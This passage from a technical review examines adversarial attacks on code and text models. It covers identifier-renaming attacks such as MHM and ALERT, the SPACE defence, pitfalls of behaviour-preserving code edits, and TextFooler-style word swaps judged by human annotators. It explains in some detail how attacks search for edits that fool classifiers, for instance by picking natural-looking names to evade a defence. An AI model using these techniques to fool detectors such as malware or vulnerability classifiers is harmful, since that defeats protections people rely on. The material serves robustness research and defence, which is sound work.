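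The main experiment trained CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, then the two most widely used pretrained networks for code, to classify functions as defective or not. Li and colleagues call the dataset Defects4J, which is a collection of Java bugs, but the C functions they describe and the 2019 paper they cite belong to a dataset called Devign.

They compared SPACE with ordinary training and four other methods. One method added copies of the code rewritten without changing its behaviour. The others shifted the embeddings of all tokens in the worst direction, shifted those of all tokens at random, or shifted only those of identifiers at random, with one shift per name. They then attacked the GraphCodeBERT versions with MHM and ALERT, which search for new identifier names that make a network misclassify the code. An attack's success rate is the share of correctly classified functions for which it makes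 the prediction wrong.

| Training | CodeBERT accuracy | GraphCodeBERT accuracy | MHM success | ALERT success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.08% | 64.06% | 55.17% | 76.95% |
| Rewritten copies of the code | 63.25% | 63.47% | 56.24% | 75.91% |
| All tokens, random shifts | 64.02% | 64.41% | 54.89% | 74.75% |
| All tokens, worst-case shifts | 64.85% | 64.45% | 52.36% | 73.53% |
| Identifiers only, random shifts | 64.57% | 65.08% | 50.27% | 69.54% |
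| Identifiers only, worst-case shifts (SPACE) | 66.01% | 66.12% | 44.32% | 65.89% |

SPACE had the highest accuracy and the lowest attack success in every column, but its protection was limited. By the two measures combined, GraphCodeBERT classified a function correctly and withstood ALERT about 15% of the time after ordinary training and 23% of the time after SPACE.

The training methods ranked in the same order when the networks had to find the function matching an English description. The score was the mean reciprocal rank, which is 100 if the right function always comes first and 50 if it always comes second. Averaged over six programming languages, CodeBERT scored 69.3 with ordinary training, 69.5 with shifts to all tokens and 70.2 with SPACE. When Li and colleagues applied a combination of three behaviour-preserving rewrites to the code, including renaming, these scores fell by 5.5,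 4.8 and 1.9 points respectively.

### Why the results do not settle the claim about keywords

Li and colleagues attribute SPACE's advantage partly to avoiding the "label flipping problem caused by small perturbations on keywords". They also say the better results from random shifts to identifiers confirm the idea behind the method. Several features of the experiment make this conclusion doubtful.

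SPACE does not shift keywords, and it applies the same shift to every occurrence of a name. The all-token method does neither, so the comparison can't show which difference helped. Inconsistent shifts to a name might hurt a network's performance even if shifts to keywords did no harm.

The methods also seem to differ in how far they move each token. In Li and colleagues' formulas, the all-token method divides one step of length $\eta$ among all the tokens of a function, while SPACE gives every identifier its own step of length $\eta$. In a function of 400 tokens, an even division would move each token by $\eta/20$, because the squares of the individual steps must sum to $\eta^2$. A single-token name would then move twenty times as far under SPACE. The real ratio will vary because gradients aren't spread evenly. Still, SPACE may do better simply because it trains the network on larger changes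 to names.

That would matter especially for the attack results, since MHM and ALERT change only names. Training on shifted names prepares a network for these specific attacks, while all-token training uses part of its step on symbols that the attacks never change. Random shifts to identifiers alone lowered ALERT's success rate from 76.95% to 69.54%, two thirds of the reduction that SPACE achieved. The advantage could therefore arise even if no keyword shift affected a label.

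All-token training also improved accuracy, by 2.77 percentage points for CodeBERT and 0.39 for GraphCodeBERT. If shifting keywords had often changed the correct labels, the networks would have trained on many wrong labels, and accuracy would probably have fallen. The general benefit of regularisation could still have masked the effect of a few wrong labels. In code search, the average score also rose slightly, although both networks lost 0.2 points on PHP.

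The small size of the shifts makes frequent flips even less likely. If the all-token runs used the same reported step length, no token could have moved by more than 0.001. Under the nearest-token rule, a shift that small could turn one keyword into another only if their embeddings were less than 0.002 apart. Each embedding has 768 numbers, so two embeddings that close would typically differ by less than 0.0001 in each number, and the network would process the two keywords almost identically even before the shift.

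The idea that shifts turn keywords into different keywords explains even less for random shifts, because very little of a random shift points toward another keyword. Yet random shifts to identifiers gave higher accuracy than random shifts to all tokens, by 0.55 points for CodeBERT and 0.67 for GraphCodeBERT. If this difference is real, something else must have produced it.

Li and colleagues trained each network once, with a single random seed, so their experiments don't show how much the scores would vary between runs. They tested each network on about 2,700 functions. For CodeBERT, SPACE's lead over all-token training comes to about 31 functions. For GraphCodeBERT, training with worst-case shifts to all tokens beat training with random shifts by one function. SPACE's lead is more convincing than that difference because it appears on both networks and on other tasks.

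Identifiers are not always safe to change either. Li and colleagues' definition includes function names, with no exception for library functions. In C, `strcpy` copies a text into a block of memory, while `strcat` adds it after the text already there. Both take the same two arguments, and replacing `strcpy` with `strcat` can make a program write past the end of the block, a typical security flaw. Using the same replacement everywhere in the function doesn't help, because the library defines these names elsewhere. If tiny shifts were enough to flip labels, shifting library names could flip them too, and SPACE would not have avoided the problem.

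Most importantly, Li and colleagues didn't count label flips. They didn't turn shifted vectors back into tokens or ask anyone to relabel the resulting functions. These comparisons would test their explanation more directly:

| Missing control | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Shift only keywords, operators and delimiters | Whether such shifts do any harm in training |
| Shift all tokens, with one shift per name | Whether consistent shifts to names explain the gain |
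| Shift only identifiers, separately at each occurrence | Whether leaving keywords alone is enough |
| Move each token equally far under both methods | Whether SPACE benefits from larger shifts |
| Turn shifted vectors into the nearest tokens and relabel any changed programs | Whether any correct label flipped |
| Repeat all runs with several seeds | Whether the differences exceed chance |

The keyword-only run would be especially informative. If shifts to keywords flip labels, accuracy should fall. If the shifts instead have the effect that Miyato and colleagues saw with "good" and "bad", the network might become better at telling keywords apart.

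### Later work up to 2026

Later researchers also changed only identifiers. In *Improving vulnerability type prediction and line-level detection via adversarial training-based data augmentation*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained three networks to name the type of security flaw in a C or C++ function and find the lines responsible. They first shifted the identifiers' embeddings by random noise, with larger shifts for names that received more of the network's attention. They then used three gradient steps to make the shifts more harmful to the network's predictions.

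The gains were much larger than in the 2022 experiments. For predicting the type of flaw, the F1 score rose from 59.65% to 72.81% with CodeBERT, from 62.58% to 73.94% with GraphCodeBERT and from 64.27% to 74.76% with CodeT5, a network that can also generate code. But Chen and colleagues only compared training with and without the shifts, and did not test shifting all tokens or only keywords. Their results therefore support shifting identifiers but don't show whether shifting anything else is harmful.

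In one of their checks, CodeT5's F1 score was 73.42% when the bound on the shifts was 0.01, 74.76% at 0.02 and 71.14% at 0.05. They attribute the drop at 0.05 to "excessive semantic noise". None of these runs shifted a keyword's embedding, so training can get worse as shifts grow even when no keyword changes its meaning. The lower scores of all-token training in 2022 are therefore not necessarily a sign of flipped labels.

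A separate group has also tested SPACE again. Han, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models*, compared several defences for CodeBERT. For defect detection, SPACE raised accuracy from 61.86% to 64.23% and reduced the success of all three attacks:

| Attack | Ordinary training | SPACE |
|---|---|---|
| MHM | 36.12% | 23.40% |
| ALERT | 46.80% | 29.85% |
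| CODA | 44.39% | 28.64% |

Han and colleagues describe CODA as an attack on the structure of code, whereas MHM and ALERT target names. SPACE reduced the success of each attack by about 35%, so its benefit seems to extend beyond renaming to kinds of change it doesn't train on. The result doesn't show that sparing keywords caused this benefit, because Han and colleagues didn't test shifting the embeddings of all tokens.

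Other defences in their comparison were stronger than SPACE. RoPGen, which trains on automatic changes of coding style, reduced ALERT's success to 21.47%. Their own method reduced it to 8.74%, with an accuracy of 62.15%. It needs no further training and no access to embeddings. It makes 100 copies of a function, randomly changes characters in 90% of the identifiers in each copy, and takes the network's most common answer across the copies. This takes about 0.7 seconds per function, compared with less than 0.02 seconds for a network trained with SPACE or RoPGen.

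They move away from adversarial training because it requires access to a model's parameters and because they consider it too resource-intensive for large models such as CodeLlama. To justify changing only names, they show a C function that no longer compiles because random characters have been inserted into its keywords and punctuation. The example supports their choice because their method edits the program's text. It provides no evidence about training on perturbed embeddings, since a small shift to the embedding of `static` leaves the text unchanged.

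## Changing code without changing its behaviour

Most researchers who test or attack code models work from a list of permitted edits. Each edit is a general rule, such as "rename a local variable", and the researcher argues once that applying the rule never changes a program's behaviour. If the argument is right, every program in the perturbation set behaves like the original, and on most tasks the original label still applies.

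*Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen, 2025) collects from 28 publications 94 edits intended to preserve a program's behaviour. Renaming variables is the most common and appears in 25 of the publications. Adding dead code (code that never runs or has no effect) appears in 12, turning `for` loops into `while` loops in 9, and reordering statements in 5. All of these edits preserve behaviour only under certain conditions.

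### What each edit requires

Renaming preserves behaviour only if the new name is unused, the tool changes every occurrence, and no code elsewhere depends on the old name. If the new name is already in use, two variables can merge, as `x` and `s` did in `total`.

Dead code looks safer, because it adds something without touching what is there. A typical example is `if False: x = 5`, which never assigns anything. But consider this Python function, which reads a variable defined outside it:

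```python
limit = 10

def too_big(x):
    return x > limit
```

If a tool inserts `if False: limit = 0` above the `return`, every call fails. The assignment makes `limit` local to the function, even though the line never runs, so the name no longer refers to the outer variable and has no value. The inserted code must therefore use fresh names as well. Its position matters too. Java rejects a statement placed directly after a `return`. Yefet and colleagues describe adding an unused declaration at the end of each Java method, which is legal only if the method doesn't end by returning something. (In their printed examples that do return a value, the declaration comes first.)

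Two neighbouring statements can trade places if neither writes anything that the other reads or writes. If $R_i$ is the set of memory locations that statement $i$ reads and $W_i$ the set it writes, the condition is

$$W_1 \cap (R_2 \cup W_2) = \emptyset \quad \text{and} \quad W_2 \cap R_1 = \emptyset$$

Neither statement may print something or stop with an error, either, since the order would then be visible from outside. The condition is hard to check because the sets contain memory locations and the program's text contains only names:

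```python
xs[0] = 0
first = ys[0]
```

These lines share no variables, but if a caller passes the same list, say [5, 6], as both `xs` and `ys`, then `first` is 0 in this order and 5 if the lines are swapped.

To turn a Python `for` loop into a `while` loop, a tool adds a counter `i`, repeats the body while `i < len(xs)`, and fetches each entry with `x = xs[i]`. Apart from the problem with `continue` described earlier, this works for lists. With a dictionary, however, the `for` loop goes through the keys, whereas `xs[i]` looks up a value. Given the dictionary `{0: 5, 1: 7}`, `total` returns 1 with the `for` loop and 12 with the `while` loop.

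Smaller edits in the collection have conditions of their own:

| Edit | Condition | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| `a() < b()` becomes `b() > a()` | Neither call affects the other | The calls happen in the opposite order |
| The branches of an `if` trade places and `not` goes in front of the condition | `not` applies to the whole condition | `a or b` becomes `not a or b`, and the wrong branch runs when both are true |
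| `i++` becomes `++i` | Nothing uses the value of the expression | `y = i++` stores the old value of `i`, `y = ++i` the new one |
| A copy of the loop body goes in front of the loop | The body contains no `break` or `continue` | A copied `break` ends an outer loop, or is illegal if there is none |

### How attacks search the permitted edits

Renaming variables alone gives an attacker more options than anyone could try. If a function has five variables and each can take any of 10,000 names, the function has about $10^{20}$ possible versions. The attacks published between 2019 and 2022 differ mainly in how they search this space.

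Yefet and colleagues used the network's own gradients. They represent a variable's name as a vector $v$ with one entry for every name the network knows, which is 1 for the current name and 0 for all others. They then take a step in the direction that raises the loss:

$$v' = v + \eta \, \nabla_v \, \ell\big(f_\theta(x), y\big)$$

The resulting vector is not itself a name, so the attack renames the variable to the name that corresponds to the vector's largest entry. It then checks the prediction and repeats the step if necessary. To force a particular wrong prediction, the attack instead takes steps that reduce the loss for that prediction.

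Renaming one variable this way made a network called code2vec misname 94% of the Java functions it had named correctly. Randomly chosen names succeeded on 66% with the same number of attempts, so the gradient explains only part of the success. When the attack had to produce a particular wrong name, its success rate ranged from 17% to 90% across ten target names. Attacks on another network, which chooses the right variable for a gap in C# code, succeeded only 42% of the time.

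Computing gradients requires access to a model's parameters, but MHM, an attack from 2020, needs only the model's output probabilities. *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* notes that MHM renames identifiers with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method of random sampling. MHM always accepts a proposed name if it lowers the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. It sometimes accepts a name that raises that probability, which lets the search escape from dead ends.

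*Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan and colleagues) combines different kinds of edits. Its attack applies a sequence of edits with gaps for new names or strings, then uses gradients to fill the gaps. The eight edits allow 32,768 sequences of length five, so the attack tried ten random sequences per function. An F1 score measured how well a network's suggested function names matched the real ones. On one set of Java functions, the score fell from 32.3 to 17.2 when the attacker could make one edit, and to 9.8 with five. In a test of single edits on another dataset, wrapping the function in error-handling code lowered the score by 9.4 points and adding dead code by 7.7, but renaming a local variable lowered it by only 2.2. One of the eight edits, the added print statement described earlier, strictly speaking changes behaviour.

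Gradient attacks tend to choose strange names. Yefet and colleagues, for example, fooled the C# network by renaming `destination` to `scsqbhj`. A defender can exploit this by hiding the variable whose embedding is furthest from the others, if it is far enough away. In their tests, this defence cut the success of renaming attacks on code2vec from 94% to 26% and lowered F1 by about two points. ALERT, which Zhou Yang and colleagues presented in 2022, therefore chooses names that look natural. A pretrained model proposes names that suit the surrounding code, and the attack picks harmful ones. In the two comparisons that included SPACE, ALERT fooled ordinarily trained networks more often than MHM did. So restricting an attack to plausible names does not make it weak, at least when the search is good.

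### Keeping the label of a particular task

All of these attacks rely on the assumption that unchanged behaviour means an unchanged label. Bielik and Vechev allow behaviour to change as long as the label stays the same. For type prediction in JavaScript and TypeScript, they replace strings, numbers and truth values, and add parameters to functions.

The tests used up to 1,300 edited versions for each expression. Five kinds of network predicted 83% to 89% of the types correctly on unedited code, but predicted the right type under every edit for only 45% to 52% of the expressions. In one example, renaming the parameter `hex` to `color` made a network predict that it was a number, although it was still a string.

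These edits also preserve the label only under certain conditions. In TypeScript, `user["name"]` may be a string and `user["age"]` a number. Replacing `"name"` with `"age"` swaps one string for another, but it changes the type of the whole expression from string to number. Researchers therefore have to write a list of label-preserving edits as carefully as a list of behaviour-preserving ones, and they have to write a new one for every task.

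Bielik and Vechev call label-preserving edits a strict superset of behaviour-preserving ones. This follows from their definition, which counts an edit as behaviour-preserving only if it also keeps the label. In the ordinary sense of "behaviour", neither set contains the other. Replacing a number may change what a program does without changing its label, and if the label is a name, renaming may change it without affecting what the program does.

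Renaming a variable doesn't change how a program runs, but it can change the label, depending on how the dataset defines the correct answer. Suppose a network has to guess a variable's name. If the dataset takes the answer from the program itself, renaming `total_price` to `z` changes the answer to `z`, but `total_price` is still a good answer if people judge whether a proposed name fits. Yefet and colleagues avoided this problem in their C# experiment, where the answer is one of several variables, by renaming only a variable that was neither the right answer nor the wrong answer they wanted the network to give.

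### Checking the edits by hand

Researchers often reuse each other's tools for making these edits. Hort and colleagues wanted to do the same, but first checked the edits the tools make. Of the 28 publications they found, 19 shared their code, and seven of those had tools for C or C++. They excluded three that implement only one edit. The remaining four were NatGen, a method for training code models; CodeImitator and RoPGen, which concern identifying a program's author by style; and LimitsOfML4Vuln, which tests vulnerability detectors on edited functions and on functions paired with their patches.

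These tools provided 39 edits that could apply to the C and C++ functions in Devign, a collection labelled for security flaws. Hort and colleagues applied each edit to real functions and read up to 20 results, rejecting the edit if any result behaved differently from the original. They rejected 23 of the 39. None of NatGen's edits were among the 16 that passed.

They describe two of the errors in the paper. RoPGen's renaming tool overlooked assembly code, low-level instructions that C programmers sometimes write inside a function. Another edit moves the declaration of a variable into the loop that uses it, which goes wrong if a later loop needs the variable too:

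```c
int i;
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) { read(i); }
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) { check(i); }
```

After the edit, the first loop begins with `for (int i = 0;` and the line above it is gone. The variable now exists only inside that loop, so the second loop refers to an undeclared `i`. The compiler would normally reject this, but if the file also has a global variable called `i`, the program compiles and the second loop overwrites the global.

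Hort and colleagues attribute such failures partly to special cases that didn't occur in the data the tools were written for. Some tools are also designed to work on whole files, whereas Devign contains single functions. Edits such as adding imports therefore couldn't be used, and one tool sometimes needs a second file whose style it can imitate.

A single bad result was enough to reject an edit, so the failure of 23 of the 39 edits does not mean an error rate of 59%. An edit that goes wrong in 5% of functions has a 64% chance of failing a check of 20 functions, so many of the 23 may be correct most of the time. The paper also doesn't report how many failures a compiler would have caught and how many silently changed the result. Some failures may come from running a tool on code it wasn't meant for.

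Hort and colleagues acknowledge that the 16 edits that passed could still contain mistakes. An edit that goes wrong in 1% of functions would pass a check of 20 about 82% of the time. Even if all 20 results are correct, the true error rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Some edits could be checked on only three functions because they applied to no others in the test set.

These 16 edits changed 49% of the predictions of VulBERTa and PLBART, two networks trained to find security flaws, which is about as many as a coin toss would change. Hort and colleagues had hoped to improve accuracy by taking a vote over the original function and its edited copies, but this lowered VulBERTa's accuracy from 64.7% to 51.4%, which is worse than always answering "not vulnerable". Since the edits include adding whitespace and comments, the networks evidently depended heavily on the exact form of their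 input.

### What this means for attack success rates

If an edit changes the correct label, the model's new prediction may be right, and the case should not count towards an attack's success rate.

Rare mistakes in the edits can considerably inflate an attack's success rate, because the attack tries many edited versions of a program and keeps the one that changes the prediction. Suppose 1% of the edited versions have a different correct label and the model classifies all of those correctly. An attack that tries 100 independent versions of each program has a 63% chance of including at least one of them. When it does, it reports a success even if the model never makes a mistake. Real models are much less reliable, so the inflation would be smaller.

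Hort and colleagues didn't check the attacks by Yefet, Ramakrishnan and their colleagues, which work on other languages, or MHM and ALERT, which only rename identifiers. Careful renaming of local variables is about the simplest edit to get right. The audit therefore gives good reason to distrust results that depend on rewriting loops or moving declarations in C, but less reason to distrust the results for renaming. An edit that the audit rejected may also have left the label unchanged. For example, a function that no longer compiles because of a missing declaration may contain the same security flaw as before.

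Inspecting a random sample of an attack's successes would be an easy way to find out, since only successes count toward the published rate. If 10 out of 100 sampled successes had a new correct label, a reported rate of 60% would drop to roughly 54%, or a little above that if the attack could have found a valid edit for some of those programs.

### Compiling, testing and proving

Compiling the edited program catches undeclared variables and misplaced `break` statements, but not edits that change a result without causing a compile error. Compiling also requires the rest of the project, which datasets of single functions usually leave out.

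Tests can catch silent changes if they include the right input. An example in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* by Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025) shows how easily they can miss one. The original function adds up the even numbers in a list. The edited version handles the last entry separately, after the loop:

```python
if n % 2 == 0:
    sum += n
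else:
    sum += n
```

The last line should add 0. As printed, the function adds the final number even if it is odd, so it returns 5 instead of 2 for [1, 2, 3]. For [1, 2, 3, 4] it returns 6, as the original does. This is probably a misprint rather than a fault in their software, but a test suite whose lists all end in even numbers would not detect the error.

A proof can show that an edit preserves behaviour on all inputs. One option is to prove that an editing rule is correct for every program that meets its conditions, and have the tool check those conditions each time. The other is to prove that each edited program matches its original. For renamed local variables in C, comparing the compiled versions is usually enough, because machine code without debugging information doesn't contain those names. An optimising compiler also removes most dead code, so renaming variables and adding dead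 code are both much easier to check this way than the mutants on which this comparison did poorly. Hort and colleagues call for a shared library of edits with proofs of correctness, so that research groups don't each have to write and check their own.

### Current language models

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska tested nine language models on predicting what a Python program returns for a given input. They used 479 programming contest solutions from the LiveCodeBench benchmark and 800 short functions from CRUXEval. For each kind of edit, they made up to two edited versions of each program and ran them to confirm that they still passed the benchmark's checks. These checks are enough for this task because the label is only the program's output for one input.

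The two strongest models, both from late 2025, had these percentages of correct predictions:

| Edit | GPT-5.2, LiveCodeBench | Gemini 3, LiveCodeBench | GPT-5.2, CRUXEval | Gemini 3, CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1 | 100.0 | 86.0 | 76.8 |
| Renamed variable | 98.5 | 68.1 | 87.0 | 66.2 |
| Mirrored comparison | 81.0 | 76.0 | 47.9 | 50.9 |
| Swapped `if` and `else` | 78.3 | 71.4 | 52.9 | 41.2 |
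| `for` turned into `while` | 72.4 | 55.3 | 42.2 | 29.1 |
| Last rounds of a loop moved after it | 29.0 | 29.6 | 23.0 | 24.4 |

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska conclude that even these models are fragile, with losses of up to 70 points. But most of the largest losses probably arise because programs that the edit couldn't change were counted as failures. An edit that moves rounds of a loop, for example, can't be applied to a program without one. Yet every LiveCodeBench percentage for every edit corresponds to a whole number of programs out of 479, the full benchmark.

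The last row supports this reading. All nine models, weak and strong, kept between 24% and 33% of their original LiveCodeBench score. GPT-5.2 solved 139 of these edited programs and Gemini 3 solved 142. If only about 145 programs contained a suitable loop, both models solved nearly all of them.

Some of Gemini 3's losses must be real, however. GPT-5.2 solved 472 programs with a renamed variable, so at least that many existed, and Gemini 3 solved only 326. By the same reasoning, Gemini 3 failed on at least 82 programs with a converted loop, although it had solved all the originals. A few of these failures may be timeouts, because each program had a five-minute limit. The LiveCodeBench figures don't show that any edit did much harm to GPT-5.2's performance.

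Renaming raised the LiveCodeBench scores of the other eight models by as much as 14 points, which is odd if unfamiliar names confuse them. The scores may have risen because having two edited versions gave the models two chances to be right. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska point out that the newest models may have seen LiveCodeBench in training, so their original scores could be too high. Part of a drop after an edit would then come from a model no longer being able to recall the answer.

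Finding faults is a different task, and one where models did worse. Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, planted single-line faults in 1,307 Java and Python programs, such as a loop that runs one round too many, and asked ten models to name the faulty line. When a model succeeded, they edited the program without touching the fault and asked again. The models, of which Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the newest, now failed in 78% of cases. They still found the fault in these shares of the edited programs:

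| Edit | Faults found again |
|---|---|
| Misleading variable names | 29.0% |
| Misleading comments | 25.6% |
| Dead code | 20.4% |

The 78% overstates the effect of the edits, because Haroon and colleagues kept only the programs on which a model had already succeeded, and they report no second attempt at the unedited ones. A model that found each fault with a probability of 40%, independently each time, would fail on 60% of the programs it had got right if it were tested on them again without any edits. Real models are more consistent than that, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 initially found only 32% to 59% of the Python faults, depending on the type of fault, so some of its successes were probably lucky.

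Other results in the experiment don't depend on this comparison. When Haroon and colleagues made the same kind of edit eight times instead of once, the share of faults found again fell from 43% to 29% in Python and from 16% to 9% in Java. Luck on the first attempt can't explain that drop. Dead code also did more damage than misleading names, perhaps partly because it makes a program longer and pushes the fault further down. More than half of the faults that models located correctly were in the first quarter of a program.

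### Edits that make code harder to read

An edit can make a program much harder to read without changing its behaviour. In one example, Haroon and colleagues rename the function `solveNQueens`, which places queens on a chessboard so that none can attack another, to `howManyQueens`. They also rename the variable `board` to `final_result` and add a comment that describes the code wrongly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found a fault planted in the code before these changes but blamed a different line afterwards. A human reviewer might have done the same. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska cite research showing that names affect how well people understand code.

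The label is still correct in such a test, because the fault is in the same line regardless of the comments. But people might fail the test too, which affects what a failure means. A model that relies on a false comment may follow code perfectly well when nobody is trying to mislead it, so the 26% for misleading comments is better evidence of reliance on comments than of how well a model understands loops. Random names are a fairer test of that understanding, and GPT-5.2 passed it.

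Whether unnatural code belongs in the perturbation set depends on who might write it. Malware writers have no reason to keep their code readable, so a malware detector must handle names like `scsqbhj`. For a tool that helps programmers with their own code, ordinary edits matter more. Bielik and Vechev suggest focusing on changes that developers commonly make, especially if no model can withstand every possible change.

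The objection is strongest when the label depends on a reader's judgement. If the task is to decide whether code is clear enough to accept into a project, replacing `board` with `final_result` can change the right answer from yes to no, and a model that then changes its answer is correct. Choosing natural-looking names, as ALERT does, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A list of prices called `dates` looks natural but will mislead a reader more than one called `scsqbhj`. For such tasks, someone has to ask people whether the edit has changed the label.

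## Changing words in text and asking people whether the label survived

For ordinary text, nearly every label depends on a reader's judgement. A film review is positive if people take it as praise, and no program can settle whether it is. Attack designers can't ask a reader about each of the thousands of altered sentences an attack tries, so they use automatic checks instead. Several research groups have since shown the altered texts to people, who often disagreed with the checks.

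### How attacks estimate whether meaning has survived

TextFooler, which Jin and colleagues introduced in 2019, ranks the words of a text by how much each one matters to the classifier's prediction. Starting with the most important, it swaps in similar words until the prediction changes. Attacks of this kind restrict the swaps with some or all of these checks:

| Check | How it works | A bad swap it can miss |
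|---|---|---|
| Synonym list | A thesaurus must list the two words together | "high school" becomes "tall school" |
| Nearby word vectors | The two words' embeddings need a minimum cosine similarity, 0.5 in TextFooler | "riveting" becomes "baffling" |
| Sentence similarity | A network turns each whole sentence into a vector, and the two vectors need a minimum similarity | "so good" becomes "so bad" |
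| Part of speech | A noun must replace a noun, a verb a verb | "ride" becomes "motorbike" |
| Grammar | Proofreading software must find no new mistakes | "plummeted" becomes "soared" |
| Limit on changed words | The attack may change, say, 20% of the words | "hardly memorable" becomes "just memorable" |

The usual thesaurus is WordNet, which groups English words into 117,000 sets of synonyms. *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) combines it with HowNet, which tags each word with basic units of meaning. For example, "apple" is tagged "fruit" and "computer".

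These checks are still in use. The attack in *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) draws its substitutes from synonym sets and filters them by part of speech. It then scores each altered text by sentence similarity, number of changed words, new grammatical errors and how unlikely the wording is under a language model. *RTD-Guard* (2026) proposes a way to detect attacks and tests it on TextFooler and three other attacks from 2019 and 2020.

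The checks can all miss the same change of label. Changing "good" to "bad" in the review "This movie is so good" replaces a single adjective with another and causes no grammatical error. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov, 2022) reports a similarity of 0.90 between the two sentences, measured with the Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler also uses. An attack with a similarity threshold of 0.85 would accept the new sentence. If the classifier then answers "negative", the attack is counted as a success even though the classifier is right.

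A threshold of 0.91 would exclude "bad". It would also exclude "This movie is so tasty", which scores 0.89 and is odd but still praise. No threshold on this measure can accept "tasty" and reject "bad".

### Why opposites have similar vectors

Most word vectors come from training a model to predict which words occur near each other. In one common method, each word $w$ has a vector $v_w$, each possible neighbour $c$ has a vector $u_c$, and the model's probability of finding $c$ near $w$ is

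$$P(c \mid w) = \frac{\exp(u_c \cdot v_w)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(u_{c'} \cdot v_w)}$$

Training adjusts the vectors so that each word's neighbours in real text get a high probability. If two words had the same neighbours in the same proportions, one vector would work equally well for both. Opposites come close to this because people use them to talk about the same things. "Good" and "bad", for example, both follow "the food was" and both describe films, service and weather. Yang and colleagues report that in one widely used set of vectors, the closest words to "expensive" are "pricey", "cheaper" and "costly".

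Herel and colleagues argue that sentence encoders have the same problem because much of their training also consists of predicting text from its surroundings. Attacks that blank out a word and let a language model fill the gap have it too, because, as Yang and colleagues point out, "good" and "bad" are equally fluent after "the food was".

One remedy is to correct the vectors after training. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, move listed synonyms closer together and listed antonyms further apart. If $d$ is the cosine distance between two words, a synonym pair has a penalty of $d$ and an antonym pair a penalty of $\max(0, 1-d)$. A third term keeps words close to their old neighbours, so unlisted words move along with listed ones.

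In the film-review network that Miyato and colleagues trained, the cosine distance between "good" and "bad" was 0.361. Their similarity of about 0.64 would satisfy TextFooler's minimum of 0.5. Counter-fitting would give the pair a penalty of 0.639, which falls to zero only when the vectors are at right angles, where their similarity is 0. Counter-fitting the full set of vectors takes less than two minutes on a laptop. *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017) describes a later method that also takes other words into account when it moves a pair.

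TextFooler uses counter-fitted vectors, but it still turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". In a review, "riveting" is praise and "baffling" is a complaint, though no ordinary dictionary lists them as opposites. A list of antonyms can't include every such pair.

Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification*, measured the effect of counter-fitting. They trained a network to rewrite reviews so that a classifier would misjudge them, and two annotators read a small sample. With counter-fitted vectors, the share of texts that kept their original sentiment rose from 46% to 64%, while the share with the opposite sentiment fell only from 10% to 8%. Most of the improvement came from a drop in texts whose sentiment the annotators couldn't determine, from 44% to 28%.

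### Stricter thresholds and fewer successes

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked people to judge the output of TextFooler and an older attack, GeneticAttack. For each combination of attack and dataset, they took 100 successful examples and collected ten judgements of each example from paid online workers. The workers saw the original and altered text side by side and rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. Morris and colleagues required an average of at least 4 ("agree"), but TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70.

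They deliberately asked about meaning instead of similarity. People tend to call two texts similar when most of the words match, even if one changed word reverses the message.

Next they looked for thresholds that match human judgement. A survey about pairs of words led them to raise the minimum word similarity from 0.5 to 0.9. They then tried five thresholds for whole sentences, using a different encoder from TextFooler's, and chose 0.98. With these limits and a grammar check, the same search produced better texts but rarely succeeded:

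| Dataset | Meaning rating, before and after | Attack success, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41, 4.06 | 85.0%, 13.9% |
| Yelp business reviews | 3.05, 3.94 | 93.2%, 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 3.37, 4.18 | 86.6%, 10.6% |
| SNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | not rated | 94.5%, 7.2% |
| MNLI (the same question, more varied texts) | not rated | 95.1%, 14.8% |

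The word threshold mattered most. Removing it raised the attack's success rate on Rotten Tomatoes from 10.6% to 52.9%. Removing the sentence threshold instead raised it to 28.7%, and removing the grammar check raised it to 11.6%. Loose checks had also distorted comparisons between attacks. When Morris and colleagues ran both searches under the same checks, GeneticAttack succeeded slightly more often than TextFooler, which had previously seemed more effective.

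Strict thresholds also discard good substitutes, so some of the lost attacks may have been valid. Herel and colleagues estimated the number of valid attacks more directly. They left the attack unchanged, asked five people to judge up to 100 of its successes, and multiplied the success rate by the share of texts that had kept their meaning. On Rotten Tomatoes, TextFooler fooled the classifier 96.4% of the time and the annotators accepted 43 of 100 examples, so the "real" success rate was 41.5%. That is about four times the 10.6% that Morris and colleagues found with strict thresholds, though the two groups attacked different classifiers. On Yelp, the annotators accepted only 8 of 100 examples, and the rate fell from 90.5% to 7.2%.

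Herel and colleagues also built a sentence encoder. It averages the vectors from seven classifiers trained on labelled data, including review sentiment, so sentences with opposite labels tend to be far apart. The similarity of "so good" is 0.63 to "so bad" and 0.95 to "so tasty". With this encoder in TextFooler, the real success rate rose to 61.4% on Rotten Tomatoes and 36.7% on Yelp. On reviews, the encoder works partly as a second sentiment classifier, but the rate also rose on offensive tweets, from 20.4% to 30.7%, although none of the seven classifiers had been trained to recognise those.

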